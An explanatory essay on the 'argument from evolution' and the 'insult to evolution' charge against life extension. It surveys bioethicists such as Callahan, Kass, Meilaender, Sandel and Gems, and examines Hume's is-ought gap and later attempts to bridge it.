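# Does evolution tell us we ought to age? The naturalistic fallacy and the "insult to evolution" argument against life extension

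## The argument and what it claims

The argument from evolution is an objection to slowing or stopping human ageing. Its proponents argue that we grow old because of how our species evolved, and that this history gives us a reason to leave ageing alone. Some put it more bluntly and treat trying to escape ageing as defiance of evolution, or even an insult to it. Critics usually reply that evolution explains why we age but has no bearing on whether we should. The debate belongs mostly to moral philosophy and bioethics, but laboratory work has given it more practical importance. Han and de Magalhães (2026) note in *The ethics case for longevity science* that researchers have lengthened the lives of nematode worms tenfold and those of mice by half, though no treatment has done anything comparable for people.

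A recent example, Nautilus' *Is Immortality Possible?* (2026), attacks the Silicon Valley investors, including Peter Thiel, who hope to defeat death with money and biological engineering. It ends by declaring that evolution "has already delivered a verdict" on that hope, and that individual bodies die while life continues.

This is a claim about what can happen. Most of the article describes obstacles. Bodies have limited energy to divide between growth, reproduction and repair, and drugs that push old cells to regenerate also risk feeding tumours. Even as a claim about possibility, the last line goes further than the scientists in the article do. Venki Ramakrishnan, a structural biologist with a Nobel Prize, told the magazine: "I don't think it's an impossibility, but it's incredibly difficult." The absence of ageless humans so far reflects what helped our ancestors reproduce, and it can't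 settle what medicine might one day do. The writer also doesn't argue that escaping ageing would be wrong because ageing evolved. The article includes the warning that "we should not mistake the natural for the inevitable", and its writer welcomes treatments that would give people more healthy years. The one moral complaint, which doesn't depend on evolution, comes from Ramakrishnan, who regards the pursuit of extreme life spans as selfish and as a distraction from problems such as climate change.

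Still, a reader could easily come away with a rule, because courts deliver verdicts and people are supposed to obey them. The writer also describes death as "working as intended", which sounds as though somebody had intended it, and accuses Thiel of mistaking "defiance for evidence". In *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (2015), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, studied this sort of language in twenty years of British press articles, parliamentary debates and reports. It found that speakers mostly used "natural" neutrally, whereas "unnatural" often implied that something was bad, and that phrases such as "nature knows best" seldom signal belief in an actual being called Nature. People use them to talk about complexity and danger in terms of human motives, which are easier to grasp. But motives can carry authority, and an explanation then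 starts to sound like an instruction.

### The terms

Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences between individuals become more or less common according to their effect on reproduction. The reproductive fitness of a trait is the number of surviving descendants, or gene copies, that it tends to leave compared with its rivals. Fitness is distinct from health and happiness, and a trait that increases it can harm the individual who has it. The Nuffield Council's example is the male honey bee. Mating bursts his genitals inside the queen and kills him, while the colony drives out the males that never mated and leaves them to starve. In evolutionary terms, the drone that dies mating is a success. As Ramakrishnan puts it in *Will we ever achieve immortality?*, "Natural selection doesn't care how long an organism lives"; lifespan matters only through its effect on reproduction.

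"Ageing" has several meanings. *The aging-disease false dichotomy* distinguishes the passage of time from changes in the adult body. It then divides those changes into harmless or useful ones, such as a tree's continued growth or a person's gain in experience, and damaging ones, such as the muscle breakdown and uterine tumours of old worms. The argument concerns the damaging changes, so ageing here means senescence, the decline of the body after maturity that raises the risk of dying with each passing year.

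Life extension means lengthening human life by slowing, stopping or repairing that decline. People use the phrase for aims that vary widely in ambition, the most modest of which is to add healthy years. Han and de Magalhães warn against picturing this as prolonged frailty, a mistake they call the Tithonus error, after the man in Greek myth who was given eternal life but not eternal youth. Researchers in the field mostly hope to shorten the period of illness at the end of life.

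Radical life extension would let people live well past 122, the age at which Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, died in 1997. Ramakrishnan thinks that living much longer than this would require altering the biology of ageing, whereas better nutrition, public health and medicine were enough to double average life expectancy over the past 150 years.

Stopping ageing would not make people immortal. A person who never aged could still be killed by a bus or an asteroid, and Steele (2026) notes in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* that, over a long enough span, such accidents would kill anyone. Objections to living forever therefore don't automatically apply to a treatment that lets people reach 110 in good health.

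The remaining distinction is between descriptive claims, which concern what is the case, and normative claims, which concern what is good or bad or what someone ought to do. "Natural selection favours early reproduction" is descriptive, while "People should accept old age" is normative. The two are easy to confuse in a headline. Big Think's *Living Forever? Bad Idea, Say Biologists* reports a descriptive finding that when conditions change, the deaths of older individuals leave each generation slightly better adapted. To get from that finding to "bad idea", a reader has to add the normative claim that faster adaptation is worth the deaths, which the data cannot establish.

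Some people also do the reverse and answer a question about what should happen with facts about what can happen. In Scientific American's readers' discussion *How long should humans live?* (2026), one subscriber replied that cutting calories can double the life span of yeast, but adds about 30 per cent in mice and only a few per cent in primates. That is a fair answer to a different question, how long humans could live.

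### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the reasoning has three steps.

1. Human ageing is a product of evolution.
2. We ought to respect what evolution has produced.
3. Therefore we ought not to escape ageing.

Step 2 is a bridge premise, which links the descriptive claim about evolution in step 1 to the normative conclusion in step 3 about what we ought to do. People who make the argument in conversation tend to leave this premise out, and so move straight from "is" to "ought". David Hume questioned that move in the eighteenth century, and many people now call it the naturalistic fallacy, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher G. E. Moore. With the bridge premise included, the conclusion follows, provided that "respect" means "leave alone". The dispute is then over whether anyone should accept the premise.

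The word "product" in step 1 is ambiguous. A trait can be a product of evolution because selection favoured it, as with the eye, or because selection failed to remove it. According to Mc Auley (2024), in *The evolution of ageing*, biologists generally put ageing in the second class, as a by-product, although some defend theories on which ageing or death is an adaptation. Much of the bridge premise's appeal comes from admiration for things like eyes and immune systems, and it isn't obvious that this admiration should extend to traits that selection failed to remove.

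The premise must also be weaker than it first sounds. As a flat prohibition, it would rule out antibiotics, vaccination and organ transplants, which Han and de Magalhães mention as the standard counterexamples. A careful defender will say only that an evolved origin gives us *some* reason to hold back, which other considerations may outweigh. This weakens the conclusion too, and the defender must explain why the reason is strong enough to count against life extension when it plainly isn't strong enough to count against penicillin.

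The writer in Nautilus prefers treatments for age-related disease to the pursuit of immortality, partly because the treatments do not involve "fighting millions of years of evolution". But late-life diseases are also products of evolution. The article itself explains that a gene which improves fertility or survival at 20 can spread even if it raises the risk of degeneration at 70. APOE E4, a common gene variant that greatly increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease, also evolved, yet hardly anyone thinks that respect for evolution should stop doctors from countering its effects. Someone who welcomes a treatment for Alzheimer's but rejects one for ageing therefore needs a reason other than evolutionary origin.

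Many objections to life extension don't depend on the bridge premise. Bennett (2026), in *We could soon radically extend the human lifespan. Here's why we shouldn't*, worries that the added years might be unhealthy and that the drugs would reach poorer countries last, when people in some African countries already die two or three decades earlier than people in Japan. Both objections rest on explicit normative premises, and refuting the argument from evolution does not weaken them.

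### Four readings of the bridge premise

"Respect what evolution has produced" is vague enough that people can agree with it while holding at least four quite different views.

For some people, the objection is about respect for the natural order. They think escaping ageing is wrong because it refuses limits that belong to human life, whatever the results. Han and de Magalhães, who reject this objection, report that it recurs across the literature, usually as the charge that resisting ageing means resisting the human condition. The title of *Nature Knew What It Was Doing* (Cato Unbound, 2007), an essay against the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, expresses the same idea. The essayist quotes an ancient remark that life is long if you know how to use it, and says this is as true now as when average life expectancy was 30.

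The charge of insulting evolution makes most sense as a complaint about the attitude of the person trying to escape ageing. Evolution itself cannot be insulted, because it is a process with "no purpose, foresight, or intention", as *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction*, a recent paper on the biology of ageing, puts it. In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) find three complaints in the phrase "playing God": that someone usurps the role of a deity, acts out of arrogance or a drive for mastery, or takes risks beyond human understanding. The "insult" charge is probably closest to the complaint about arrogance. They reply, in the case of artificial organisms, that attitudes belong to particular people and that a scientist who wants an effective treatment need not have grandiose ones. The reply also works well for life extension,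 since a patient who would rather not become frail need not have grandiose attitudes either.

Another reading appeals to natural function. The natural function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. The Nuffield Council describes a family of views on which the evolved functions of living things determine what is right or good for them. On such a view, a human life properly includes growing up, having children, declining and making way. A related idea has a long history in medicine. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* starts from the ancient physician Galen's argument that disease is abnormal function and ageing is normal, so ageing is not a disease. The paper replies with an imaginary country called Nofruit, where everybody has scurvy. By Galen's reasoning, its inhabitants should class scurvy as a natural condition, and they would have little incentive to look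 for a cure. The example shows that a condition can be universal without having a function. A defender of the functional reading therefore has to show that ageing has a function, which most biologists doubt.

A more practical reading treats evolved traits as evidence of what is good for us. Fight Aging!'s *An Interview on Radical Life Extension* (2012) reproduces an interviewer's summary: natural selection has a "sterling engineering track record", so if we grow old and die "there must be a good reason, even if we don't understand it yet". Similarly, a subscriber in the Scientific American discussion wrote that if a simple programme controlled ageing, "evolution would have already solved the problem". That assumes evolution works to keep us alive, which fitness does not support.

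The worry behind this reading is still sensible. In 2017 the drug company Novartis reported that canakinumab, an antibody that blocks a single inflammatory molecule, cut the risk of further cardiovascular events in a trial of more than 10,000 heart attack survivors. The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless declined to approve it for that use because of the danger of severe infections. Inflammation helps the body fight infection, so suppressing it can do harm. Evolutionary reasoning might have led researchers to look for this danger, but they needed a trial to confirm it. *The right and wrong of growing old* (Foddy, 2012) examines this reading at length and rejects it for ageing, even where we know little about the biology.

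The last reading concerns the good of the species. The biologist PZ Myers, quoted in The Dish's *Immortality Is Unnatural* (2013), calls immortality "both impossible and undesirable". Myers argues that it is impossible because copying errors build up in cells and the body defends itself by limiting how long any line of cells lasts, and undesirable because it puts the individual before the population. From the population's side, Myers says, people who perpetuate themselves forever resemble cancers. Gyngell (2015), in *The ethics of human life extension*, argues more carefully that radically longer lives could in principle reduce our evolvability, a population's capacity to adapt to new conditions through cultural as well as biological mechanisms. Gyngell thinks this would be bad because it might make extinction more likely, weaken institutions that promote well-being and slow moral progress.

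These readings differ greatly in how much authority they give evolution. For someone who appeals to the natural order or to natural function, the evolved origin of ageing is itself the source of the obligation, so the charge of deriving "ought" from "is" challenges the core of the view. For someone who appeals to evidence or to the species, evolution matters because of the harm that treating ageing might do to patients or later generations. That objection would lapse if a treatment proved safe and left human adaptability intact.

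### The two names

Philosophers usually call this "the argument from evolution". The phrase appears in the subtitle of Foddy's article, which describes the argument as one that critics of human enhancement often make. Foddy uses it for the version about evidence, which holds that we understand the body's evolved workings too poorly to meddle without risking catastrophe. Gyngell's subtitle is "the second argument from evolution", and there the phrase refers to an argument about evolvability. The name therefore covers at least two arguments that have little else in common, and neither depends on the idea that we owe evolution deference.

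"Insult to evolution" is an informal label with no known author. The closest thing to it in print is probably *The extreme arrogance of anti-aging medicine* (2009), a biologist's polemic whose title suggests an offence against nature. But the arrogance described in its abstract is mostly the anti-aging movement's claim that it will do far better than the combined efforts of innumerable researchers who study the diseases of old age. Only the closing sentence, about the movement's proposal to undo in a few decades "the result of millions of years of evolution", comes close to the idea of an insult, and even there the complaint may be only that the task is too big.

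## The case for respecting the natural life span

The best-known defenders of the natural life span are bioethicists. They argue that growing up, maturing, declining and making way is good for the people who do it and for those who come after them. They don't accuse anyone of insulting evolution. Their essays do mention evolution, but some rely on it far more than others. A rough test of how much an essay relies on evolution is to remove every mention of it and see how much of the argument still holds.

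### Nature as a successful arrangement

Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, relies on evolution most openly. His Cato Unbound essay *Nature Knew What It Was Doing* responds to de Grey, who had called the fight against ageing a duty in *Old People Are People Too*. Callahan concludes that nature "arranged, through natural selection, to have all of us get old and die". He regards this as necessary for the species' survival and vitality, thinks it has worked well, and doubts that humans could invent anything better. By "nature" he means a biological fact with a good track record, and he uses that record to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a change.

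De Grey objected that biologists almost unanimously deny that selection created ageing. But Callahan could drop the point and keep most of his essay, because the biology appears only in the title and the last few sentences. His other arguments come from experience. Everyone considered it tragic when his child died a few months after birth, but when his mother died at 86, mourners said she had lived a good and full life, and nobody called her death a tragedy. Among his elderly peers, he sees no obvious link between living longer and being more satisfied. He also distrusts cheerful talk of centuries filled with new careers. Healthy, affluent people usually want to retire, people whose work is drudgery want it even more, and both would have to keep working unless their children agreed to support them for hundreds of years. He quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding on how the deaths of the old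 make room for the young: "When death is postponed, so is promotion."

De Grey, who thinks praise of ageing is mostly a way of coping with it, has a good answer to the point about mourning. Until 1800, he says, at least 40 per cent of babies died before their first birthday, and people accepted those deaths calmly. People cope better with a familiar kind of death, but that doesn't make the loss small. Callahan could still reply that a baby has had no chance at life, while a woman of 86 has had a generous one. That would make the baby's death worse, but it wouldn't make the woman's harmless.

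Ronald Bailey, a science journalist at *Reason* magazine, argues in *Prolongevity* (2004) that young people don't simply wait to be promoted. He gives the example of Bill Gates, who founded Microsoft at 20 instead of waiting to take over IBM. He concedes that universities may have more of a problem, because old professors can hold on to tenured posts.

Without the appeal to evolution, Callahan could no longer presume that the present arrangement is the best available. He would be left asking for "a road map, even a rough one", showing how work, childbearing and population would fare and how society might reverse course if things went badly. He denied wanting to ban the research. Bailey thinks even the road map is too much to ask, since nobody solved the problems of farming, electricity or antibiotics in advance. People have the same dispute about most powerful technologies, and our evolutionary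 history doesn't settle it.

### Making way for the young

Leon Kass, a physician who chaired President George W. Bush's advisory council on bioethics, tries to show that a finite life is good for each person who lives it, apart from its effects on society. He makes the argument in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things, which is adapted from a lecture in Jerusalem in 2000 and named after the Jewish toast "to life". He begins with ten more healthy years, which hardly anyone would refuse, and asks why we wouldn't then want fifteen or twenty. Kass finds no principle for deciding where to stop, and he concludes that the wish for a little more life is really a wish never to grow old and die.

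Kass then describes four benefits of having an end. It keeps us interested in life; he doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games. It makes us serious, because people who know their time is limited have a reason to use it well. It may deepen our love of beautiful things, which move us partly because they fade. It also makes nobility possible, since only someone who can die can give up their life for something higher. He admits that the desire to understand and the best friendships might keep growing in a longer life, but suspects that such exceptions are rare.

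Kass builds on this in his argument about the young. He says children are life's answer to mortality, and if they are to flower, "we must wither and give ground". He thinks even people who never died would need successors, because good health wouldn't keep them from going stale. After enough years, he says, little surprises us and we become less ambitious and less indignant at injustice, whereas the young bring hope and boldness to a world that is new to them.

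Kass raises evolution only as a question, asking whether selection might have set the human life span because a life of that length helps us raise children and hand on a culture. He opens the next paragraph with "Biological considerations aside", and the rest of his argument largely does not depend on the answer. Religion is more central to the essay. Kass recalls that in the Garden of Eden story God keeps human beings from the tree of life once they know good and bad, and that Jews are to hold to the Torah as their tree of life. He still wants the four benefits of mortality to persuade people outside that tradition, and says that he argues for them from natural reason alone.

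The four benefits come from death, and a person who aged slowly would still die. They count against life extension only if death must be close enough to feel, and Kass doesn't say how close that is. Also, his claim about staleness is psychological, and he supports it with Aristotle and common observation. In the exchange with de Grey, Bailey replied, with equally little data, that psychic energy seems to decline along with physical energy. If he is right, a treatment that preserved the brain might preserve some freshness too.

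Kass argues that slow, inevitable decline loosens our attachment to life and makes death easier to accept. *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (First Things, 2009), a sympathetic essay, raises a different problem by asking how that acceptance could survive once decline became optional. People would then have to choose natural death, and it is hard to see why they would, so the acceptance Kass describes may be possible only for people who have no choice.

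### The shape of a whole life

The fullest account of what a longer life might spoil is the ageing chapter of *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired. The Council thinks that some advocates of slower ageing picture life as a time line of identical units, so that adding units adds more of a good thing. It compares a life to a symphony, in which each part gets its character from its place in the whole. On its view, youth is what it is partly because age follows. Lengthening the whole of life, or prolonging one stage for a century, would change every part, including the childhood of someone who expected to reach 150.

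"Nature" in this chapter means the human life cycle, a pattern with a meaning of its own. The Council calls it "the whole, the healthy, human life". First Things' *More Cornerite Eugenics Apologetics* (2007) approvingly quotes Kass's more lyrical version, in which a flourishing life is "lived in rhythmned time" with an appreciation of each season. The Council describes people living long enough to know their grandchildren, with the generations close enough to feel related. If everyone stayed in their prime for decades, parents would have no obvious reason to hand over to their children, and the young would face "a glut of the able".

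The chapter barely mentions evolution. Near the end, the Council remarks that the evolution of life has produced souls with longings for the eternal, but the chapter doesn't need the remark. It depends more on the word "natural", which the Council uses to decide which changes to welcome. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 48 years in 1900 to 78 in 1999, and the Council is glad of it. It denies that the present average is ideal and wouldn't shorten lives if it could. Nor does it expect much social upheaval if doctors eliminated diabetes, cardiovascular disease and cancer, which would raise life expectancy to about 90. It argues that slowing ageing is different because it could push the maximum human life span well past 122 years, while earlier gains let more people live out the existing span.

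But the maximum life span is a record that hardly anyone comes near, so it can't be what gives an ordinary life its shape. A treatment that let most people live to 105 in good health would disturb the succession of generations far more than one person reaching 130, although only the second would break the record. The Council's real standard seems to be the three- or four-generation family, and that needs its own defence, based on what is good about such families.

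The Council admits that empirical studies of the last century's thirty-year gain in life expectancy are lacking, and that some of its members doubt that awareness of death makes people want children. It also grants that, for one individual considered alone, the advantages of slower ageing may outweigh the dangers. De Grey complained that the chapter raises unnerving possibilities without resolving them, which is partly fair. For example, the Council argues that people need a sense of spending themselves, then adds that a life without it won't necessarily be worse, only "quite different".

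### A stage of life or a disease

The Christian ethicist Gilbert Meilaender begins *Thinking About Aging*, published in First Things, by distinguishing ageing from disease. Ageing makes us more vulnerable to illness, but, he writes, "No one dies because his hair turns gray." He sees it as a normal stage of life, like puberty, which nobody regards as a problem to solve. This distinction would suggest curing the diseases of old age and accepting ageing itself.

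Meilaender immediately doubts that this policy makes sense. If it is good to defeat the diseases one at a time, it might be better to slow the process that makes people vulnerable to all of them. He is also unsure that a long, healthy life with a sudden end is a coherent ideal, because he can't see what people would die of. Their bones, immune systems and senses would first have to weaken, which means they would have to age.

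Meilaender doesn't base the distinction on evolution. The biological account of why we age "prescribes nothing", he says, and he illustrates this with a lesson nobody draws: if the point of life were to transmit DNA, we should have as many children as possible, as soon as possible, and console ourselves for any misery with the thought that we had played our part. He separates what is natural because it happens all around us from what is natural because it fulfils the kind of being we are. He thinks only the second can guide us, and that we need moral reflection to find out what it includes.

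None of the arguments in his essay therefore depends on evolution, and together they are unusually balanced. He thinks that people want a complete life as well as a long one, and that relations between generations seem to require people to be born and die. But he also thinks love is the best reason to want a longer life, because to love someone is to be glad that the person exists, and so to want more time. In the end he hesitates for a religious reason. Following Augustine, he holds that earthly delights, however sweet, can't satisfy the heart, so more time wouldn't satisfy the longing that makes us want it.

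David Gems, a biologist of ageing at University College London, rejects Meilaender's starting distinction. In *Tragedy and delight* (2011), he argues that ageing consists of a broad range of pathologies that together lead to death. In his view, ageing is no more acceptable for being universal than scurvy was in Nofruit. Doctors have already moved the boundary between ageing and disease. Until 1977, they counted Alzheimer's disease that began after 65 as natural senility.

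Gems also draws on evolution. On the standard theory, ageing serves no purpose in terms of fitness, and he infers that it is a lethal genetic disease that afflicts everyone. That inference needs some care, because "serves no purpose in terms of fitness" is a fact about selection, while "disease" also suggests something bad that doctors ought to treat. A mutation that made people contentedly childless would fail by the standard of fitness, but that alone wouldn't make it an illness.

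But Gems doesn't need his evolutionary premise either, because his main argument is about suffering. Animal experiments suggest that slowing ageing delays most diseases of late life together. This might one day relieve suffering on a scale comparable with antibiotics, and he thinks we are obliged to pursue it even if we don't particularly want the extra years. He accepts that the obligation has no natural end. On one projection he cites, average life span would rise to 112 and the maximum to 140, but similar numbers of people would still die of the diseases of ageing, at later ages. The case for slowing ageing further would then be as strong as before. Kass had worried about this lack of a stopping place. Gems finds it unsettling too, but he gives far more moral weight to the illness that treatment would postpone than to the disruption that longer lives would bring.

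### Who could be insulted?

None of these arguments requires evolution to have a point of view, but the charge of insulting it seems to. To insult someone is to express contempt for a being who has a claim to better treatment. People can insult the dead, or a stranger who doesn't understand their language, but there must be somebody whose claim to respect is at stake. Natural selection has no plan for a patient to thwart, and it loses nothing if the patient lives to 200. Slowing ageing wouldn't end natural selection either, since any inherited differences in reproduction among slow-ageing people would still change which genes became common.

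An insult needs someone to offend, and for a religious believer that could be God. Diana Schaub, a political scientist who served on the Council, said in the debate with de Grey that Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that the children of Adam not only need death but deserve it. On such a view, refusing to die might slight God. Evolution would then be at most the means that God used, and before we could call the use of medicine against ageing an offence, we would need to know what God wants, which we can't learn from fossils and genomes.

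Life extension might also insult past generations. The Council asks whether treating ageing as a condition to cure implies that all our ancestors lived lives of suffering, or fooled themselves that "their curse was just a blessing in disguise". That does sound like a slight, but we can admire how people bore a hardship without wanting it to continue. Someone who welcomed the end of smallpox didn't slight the people who had died of it, or deny that they had lived good lives.

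### Hubris and ingratitude

The attitude of someone who wants to escape ageing may still be a fault, even if it wrongs nobody. Someone who cuts down an ancient oak out of boredom shows a character flaw, even though the oak can't be insulted. Wanting to escape ageing might likewise show arrogance or ingratitude about having a human life at all, and "insult to evolution" could be a clumsy name for that.

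Michael Sandel, a political philosopher who also sat on the Council, has given the best-known account of such a fault. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel 2004) is mainly about genetic enhancement. Sandel objects to a "drive to mastery" that leaves no room for appreciating human powers as gifts, and he would still object if the techniques were safe and available to all. His objection therefore differs from the prudential one, associated with Francis Fukuyama, that meddling with human nature may backfire. His clearest example is parenthood. We don't choose our children as we choose our friends, and loving them as they come teaches what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". Even if parents who design a child neither harm it nor limit its freedom, Sandel argues, their hubris spoils their relationship with the child.

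A gift normally has a giver. Sandel calls the sense of giftedness partly religious but says it resonates beyond religion, and a reviewer in America's *Case Against Perfection* couldn't tell from his book whether his own basis for it was religious or secular. The basis may not matter much, since a person with no religious belief can still recognise that her talents are largely luck and become less vain about them. But being humble about her luck doesn't by itself mean she owes it to anyone to leave things as they are.

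Kass (2003) raises a more serious difficulty in *Beyond Therapy*, a discussion paper for his council. He agrees with Sandel about the attitude but observes that nature's gifts also include smallpox, malaria, cancer, and "decline and decay". Gratitude gives us no way to decide which gifts to accept and which to oppose. For that, Kass says, we need to know that something in our given nature is good and worth respecting, beyond the fact that we were given it. The appeal to attitude therefore still needs a defence of the value of the human life cycle.

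Sandel holds that preventing or curing illness "does not desecrate nature but honors it", because it lets natural capacities flourish. This reasoning seems to cover vaccines easily, and his own examples extend it to ageing. He says that everyone would welcome a gene therapy that reversed the muscle loss of old age, and he allows that a drug for ordinary age-related memory loss would be partly a remedy, since it would restore something the person once had. A treatment that restored arteries, joints and immune systems would seem to be remedial for the same reason, and together such treatments would amount to much of what people mean by life extension.

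Bailey imagines a germ that infects every human being in the womb and slowly wears down the immune system, so that a life of seventy years seems natural until somebody discovers the cause. A vaccine then doubles the average to 140. Few people would call it hubris to take the vaccine. Ageing may be part of us in a way the germ is not, but the vaccine would delay promotions, crowd the generations and push back the deadline that death sets just as much as a drug against ageing would. Kass and the Council would therefore have to worry about the vaccine too, which suggests that the origin of our life span was never their real concern.

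Reading glasses correct the loss of near focus that almost everyone experiences in middle age. Wearing them doesn't seem ungrateful, and Kass agrees that artificial means are not objectionable in themselves, since people have used them to improve their lot since "the needle and the fig leaf". A defender of the life cycle can say that reading glasses help a person live through old age and don't postpone it. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the size of the change, not the wearer's humility.

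Contraception is the hardest of the three. Sandel's exemption for healing doesn't cover it, because it cures no disease and deliberately blocks a healthy function that is about as central to natural selection as any. Some religious traditions condemn contraception, and they are consistent in doing so. Anyone who accepts it already accepts that people may refuse part of what evolution gave them for the sake of the life they want, and so needs some other reason to object when people refuse ageing.

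Some advocates of life extension embrace the refusal to accept natural limits. Bailey wrote in his exchange with Callahan and Schaub that people show human dignity at its highest when they try to break through the limits set by their genes, evolution and surroundings. *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, a critical review of his book in The New Atlantis, traces this outlook to modern philosophers such as John Locke, who in the reviewer's account saw the conquest of a purposeless nature as our most fitting activity. The criticism has some force, because the fact that evolution set a limit makes it neither bad nor good. Bailey still has to say what is wrong with ageing, and he can point to the debility it causes.

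Han and de Magalhães similarly treat unnaturalness as a mark of autonomy. They argue that medicine gets its power from refusing to accept what nature dictates, and that a treatment for ageing would be a "vaccine of youth" that lets people go on shaping their own lives. This is persuasive for an adult who chooses a drug, but less so for their boldest example, editing inherited genes such as APOE, which they call the ultimate form of self-determination. A change to the germline, the cells that pass genes to offspring, also affects descendants who had no say in it. Sandel's worry about parents designing their children does apply here, although a parent who only wants to spare a child Alzheimer's disease could cite Sandel's own exemption for preventing illness.

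They also want to reverse the burden of proof that Callahan placed on reformers. As decline becomes preventable, they say, defenders of "forced ageing" must explain why avoidable suffering should continue. By "forced" they mean only that people remain exposed to a harm that medicine could in principle reduce, not that anyone is coercing them. The demand would be hard to reject if doctors had a safe treatment. Until they do, it supports research more clearly than it supports any particular intervention, and neither Callahan nor Schaub wanted to ban the research.

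## The objection that no "ought" follows from evolution

Critics often reply that the argument from evolution commits the "naturalistic fallacy". In *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, Curry (2006) found at least eight supposed mistakes that writers had called by that name, including deriving "ought" from "is", treating goodness as a natural property and confusing an explanation with a justification. Curry also quotes the philosopher Michael Ruse, who joked that a student need only murmur the "magical phrase" to be confident of full marks.

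Three of these objections matter for ageing. Hume objected to writers who pass from facts to duties without explaining how. Moore objected to philosophers who define "good" as some other property, which he called the naturalistic fallacy. Many people instead use that phrase for the appeal to nature, the inference that something is good because it is natural. These objections weaken different parts of the argument about ageing: (1) ageing is a product of evolution; (2) we ought to respect what evolution has produced (the bridge premise); (3) therefore we ought not to escape ageing.

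### Hume's gap

Hume's remark comes at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He had noticed that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, then suddenly put an "ought" into every sentence. He asked them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it. In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and it is hard to see how premises about how things are could guarantee anything about how they ought to be.

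The same gap appears in arguments from God's commands. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, shows that "I ought to do X" doesn't follow from "God commands that I do X" unless we add that I ought to do whatever God commands, which is itself a moral principle. A believer who thinks God intends us to age therefore needs a bridge premise just as much as someone who argues from natural selection.

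Hume's objection applies if the argument goes straight from step 1 to step 3, but not if it includes step 2. A defender accused of the fallacy can reply, "Of course I was assuming that we should respect what evolution has produced."

The same section of the *Treatise* has an example relevant to the idea that the old should make way for the young. Hume imagines an oak or elm that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops its parent and finally destroys it. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relation to the victim, yet nobody blames the sapling, and Hume concludes that we don't discover wickedness by examining how things are related. By the same reasoning, the oak does nothing admirable by dying. Kass's phrase about withering and giving ground uses plant imagery, but its "must" has to rest on his claims about what children and societies need.

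### Attempts to cross the gap

Hume asked for an explanation but didn't prove that nobody could give one, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, lists those who have defended some form of the principle and those who have rejected it. Two names, Elizabeth Anscombe and the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior, appear on both lists. Prior defended the gap in a book of 1949 and attacked it in an article of 1960, using examples like this one:

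- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common there or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The inference is valid, because "either A or B" is true whenever A is true. Prior then asks whether the conclusion is a moral claim. If it is, he has derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together these entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral claim. Either way, he has derived a moral claim from non-moral premises.

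Pigden thinks this is a trick, and he uses a parallel example to show why. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common there or every New Zealander is a hedgehog, but nobody would say we had learned something about hedgehogs. We could replace the words after "or" with anything and the inference would still be valid. The same is true of the moral words in Prior's conclusion.

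The trick of adding an "ought" with "or" does not help someone argue from evolution that we ought not to escape ageing. The premise that ageing evolved does entail that either ageing evolved or we ought not to escape it. But to conclude that we ought not to escape it, we would also need the premise that ageing did not evolve, which contradicts the first premise.

In a more revealing example, Prior reasons that undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too. Similarly, ageing is a product of evolution, so if we ought to leave the products of evolution alone, we ought to leave ageing alone. This argument is valid, but a conditional "ought" is the most that step 1 can establish. To conclude that we ought to leave ageing alone, we must also assert step 2.

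John Searle's 1964 derivation of an "ought" from a fact about what someone said is harder to dismiss. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." Searle argued that in ordinary circumstances Jones has made a promise by saying this, that to promise is to undertake an obligation, and that Jones is therefore under an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay.

Richard Hare soon replied that the step from promising to obligation expresses a rule that only people who accept the practice of promising endorse, so it isn't a neutral report about language. An anthropologist can report that a duelling society's code requires a man to fight when challenged, without believing that he really ought to. Searle could answer that promising is too basic to social life for anyone to stand outside it in this way. Even if Searle is right, his method depends on a practice with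 rules and on a person who knowingly takes part in it. Natural selection isn't a practice, and being born doesn't involve agreeing to grow old.

### Why the gap exists

Gillian Russell, a philosopher of logic, treats Hume's gap as one of several similar barriers. Facts about the past don't entail claims about the future, and facts about particular things don't entail claims about everything. Prior's trick works against these barriers too. "Either Moore was a member of a certain Cambridge society or there will be a climate catastrophe" follows from the fact that Moore was a member, but nobody concludes that we can use logic to forecast the climate. Russell therefore thinks we should state each barrier more carefully instead of giving it up.

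Her proof of Hume's gap uses the standard way of modelling obligation, which pairs a complete set of facts with a separate list of the possible worlds that count as ideal. Something ought to be so if it is so in all the ideal worlds. If we change the list but keep the facts fixed, "ageing evolved" stays true, whereas "people ought to accept ageing" can go from true to false. The factual claim therefore doesn't entail the moral one.

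According to Pigden's (2025) review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, Russell proves that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee that the conclusion would stay true however we changed which worlds count as ideal. Prior's sentence about tea and New Zealanders falls under this exception, because if tea-drinking is common in England, the sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal.

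The exception also covers a more serious case, which George Mavrodes raised in 1964. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If so, "you cannot do X" entails "it is not the case that you ought to do X", and a conclusion about obligation follows from a plain fact. This matters for de Grey, who calls the fight against ageing a duty. If ageing were impossible to defeat, nobody could have a duty to defeat it. But that wouldn't give anyone a duty to leave ageing alone, and it would be compatible with a duty to slow ageing as far as possible. In any case, the evolution of ageing doesn't prove that ageing is unavoidable, as Ramakrishnan's remarks about immortality made clear.

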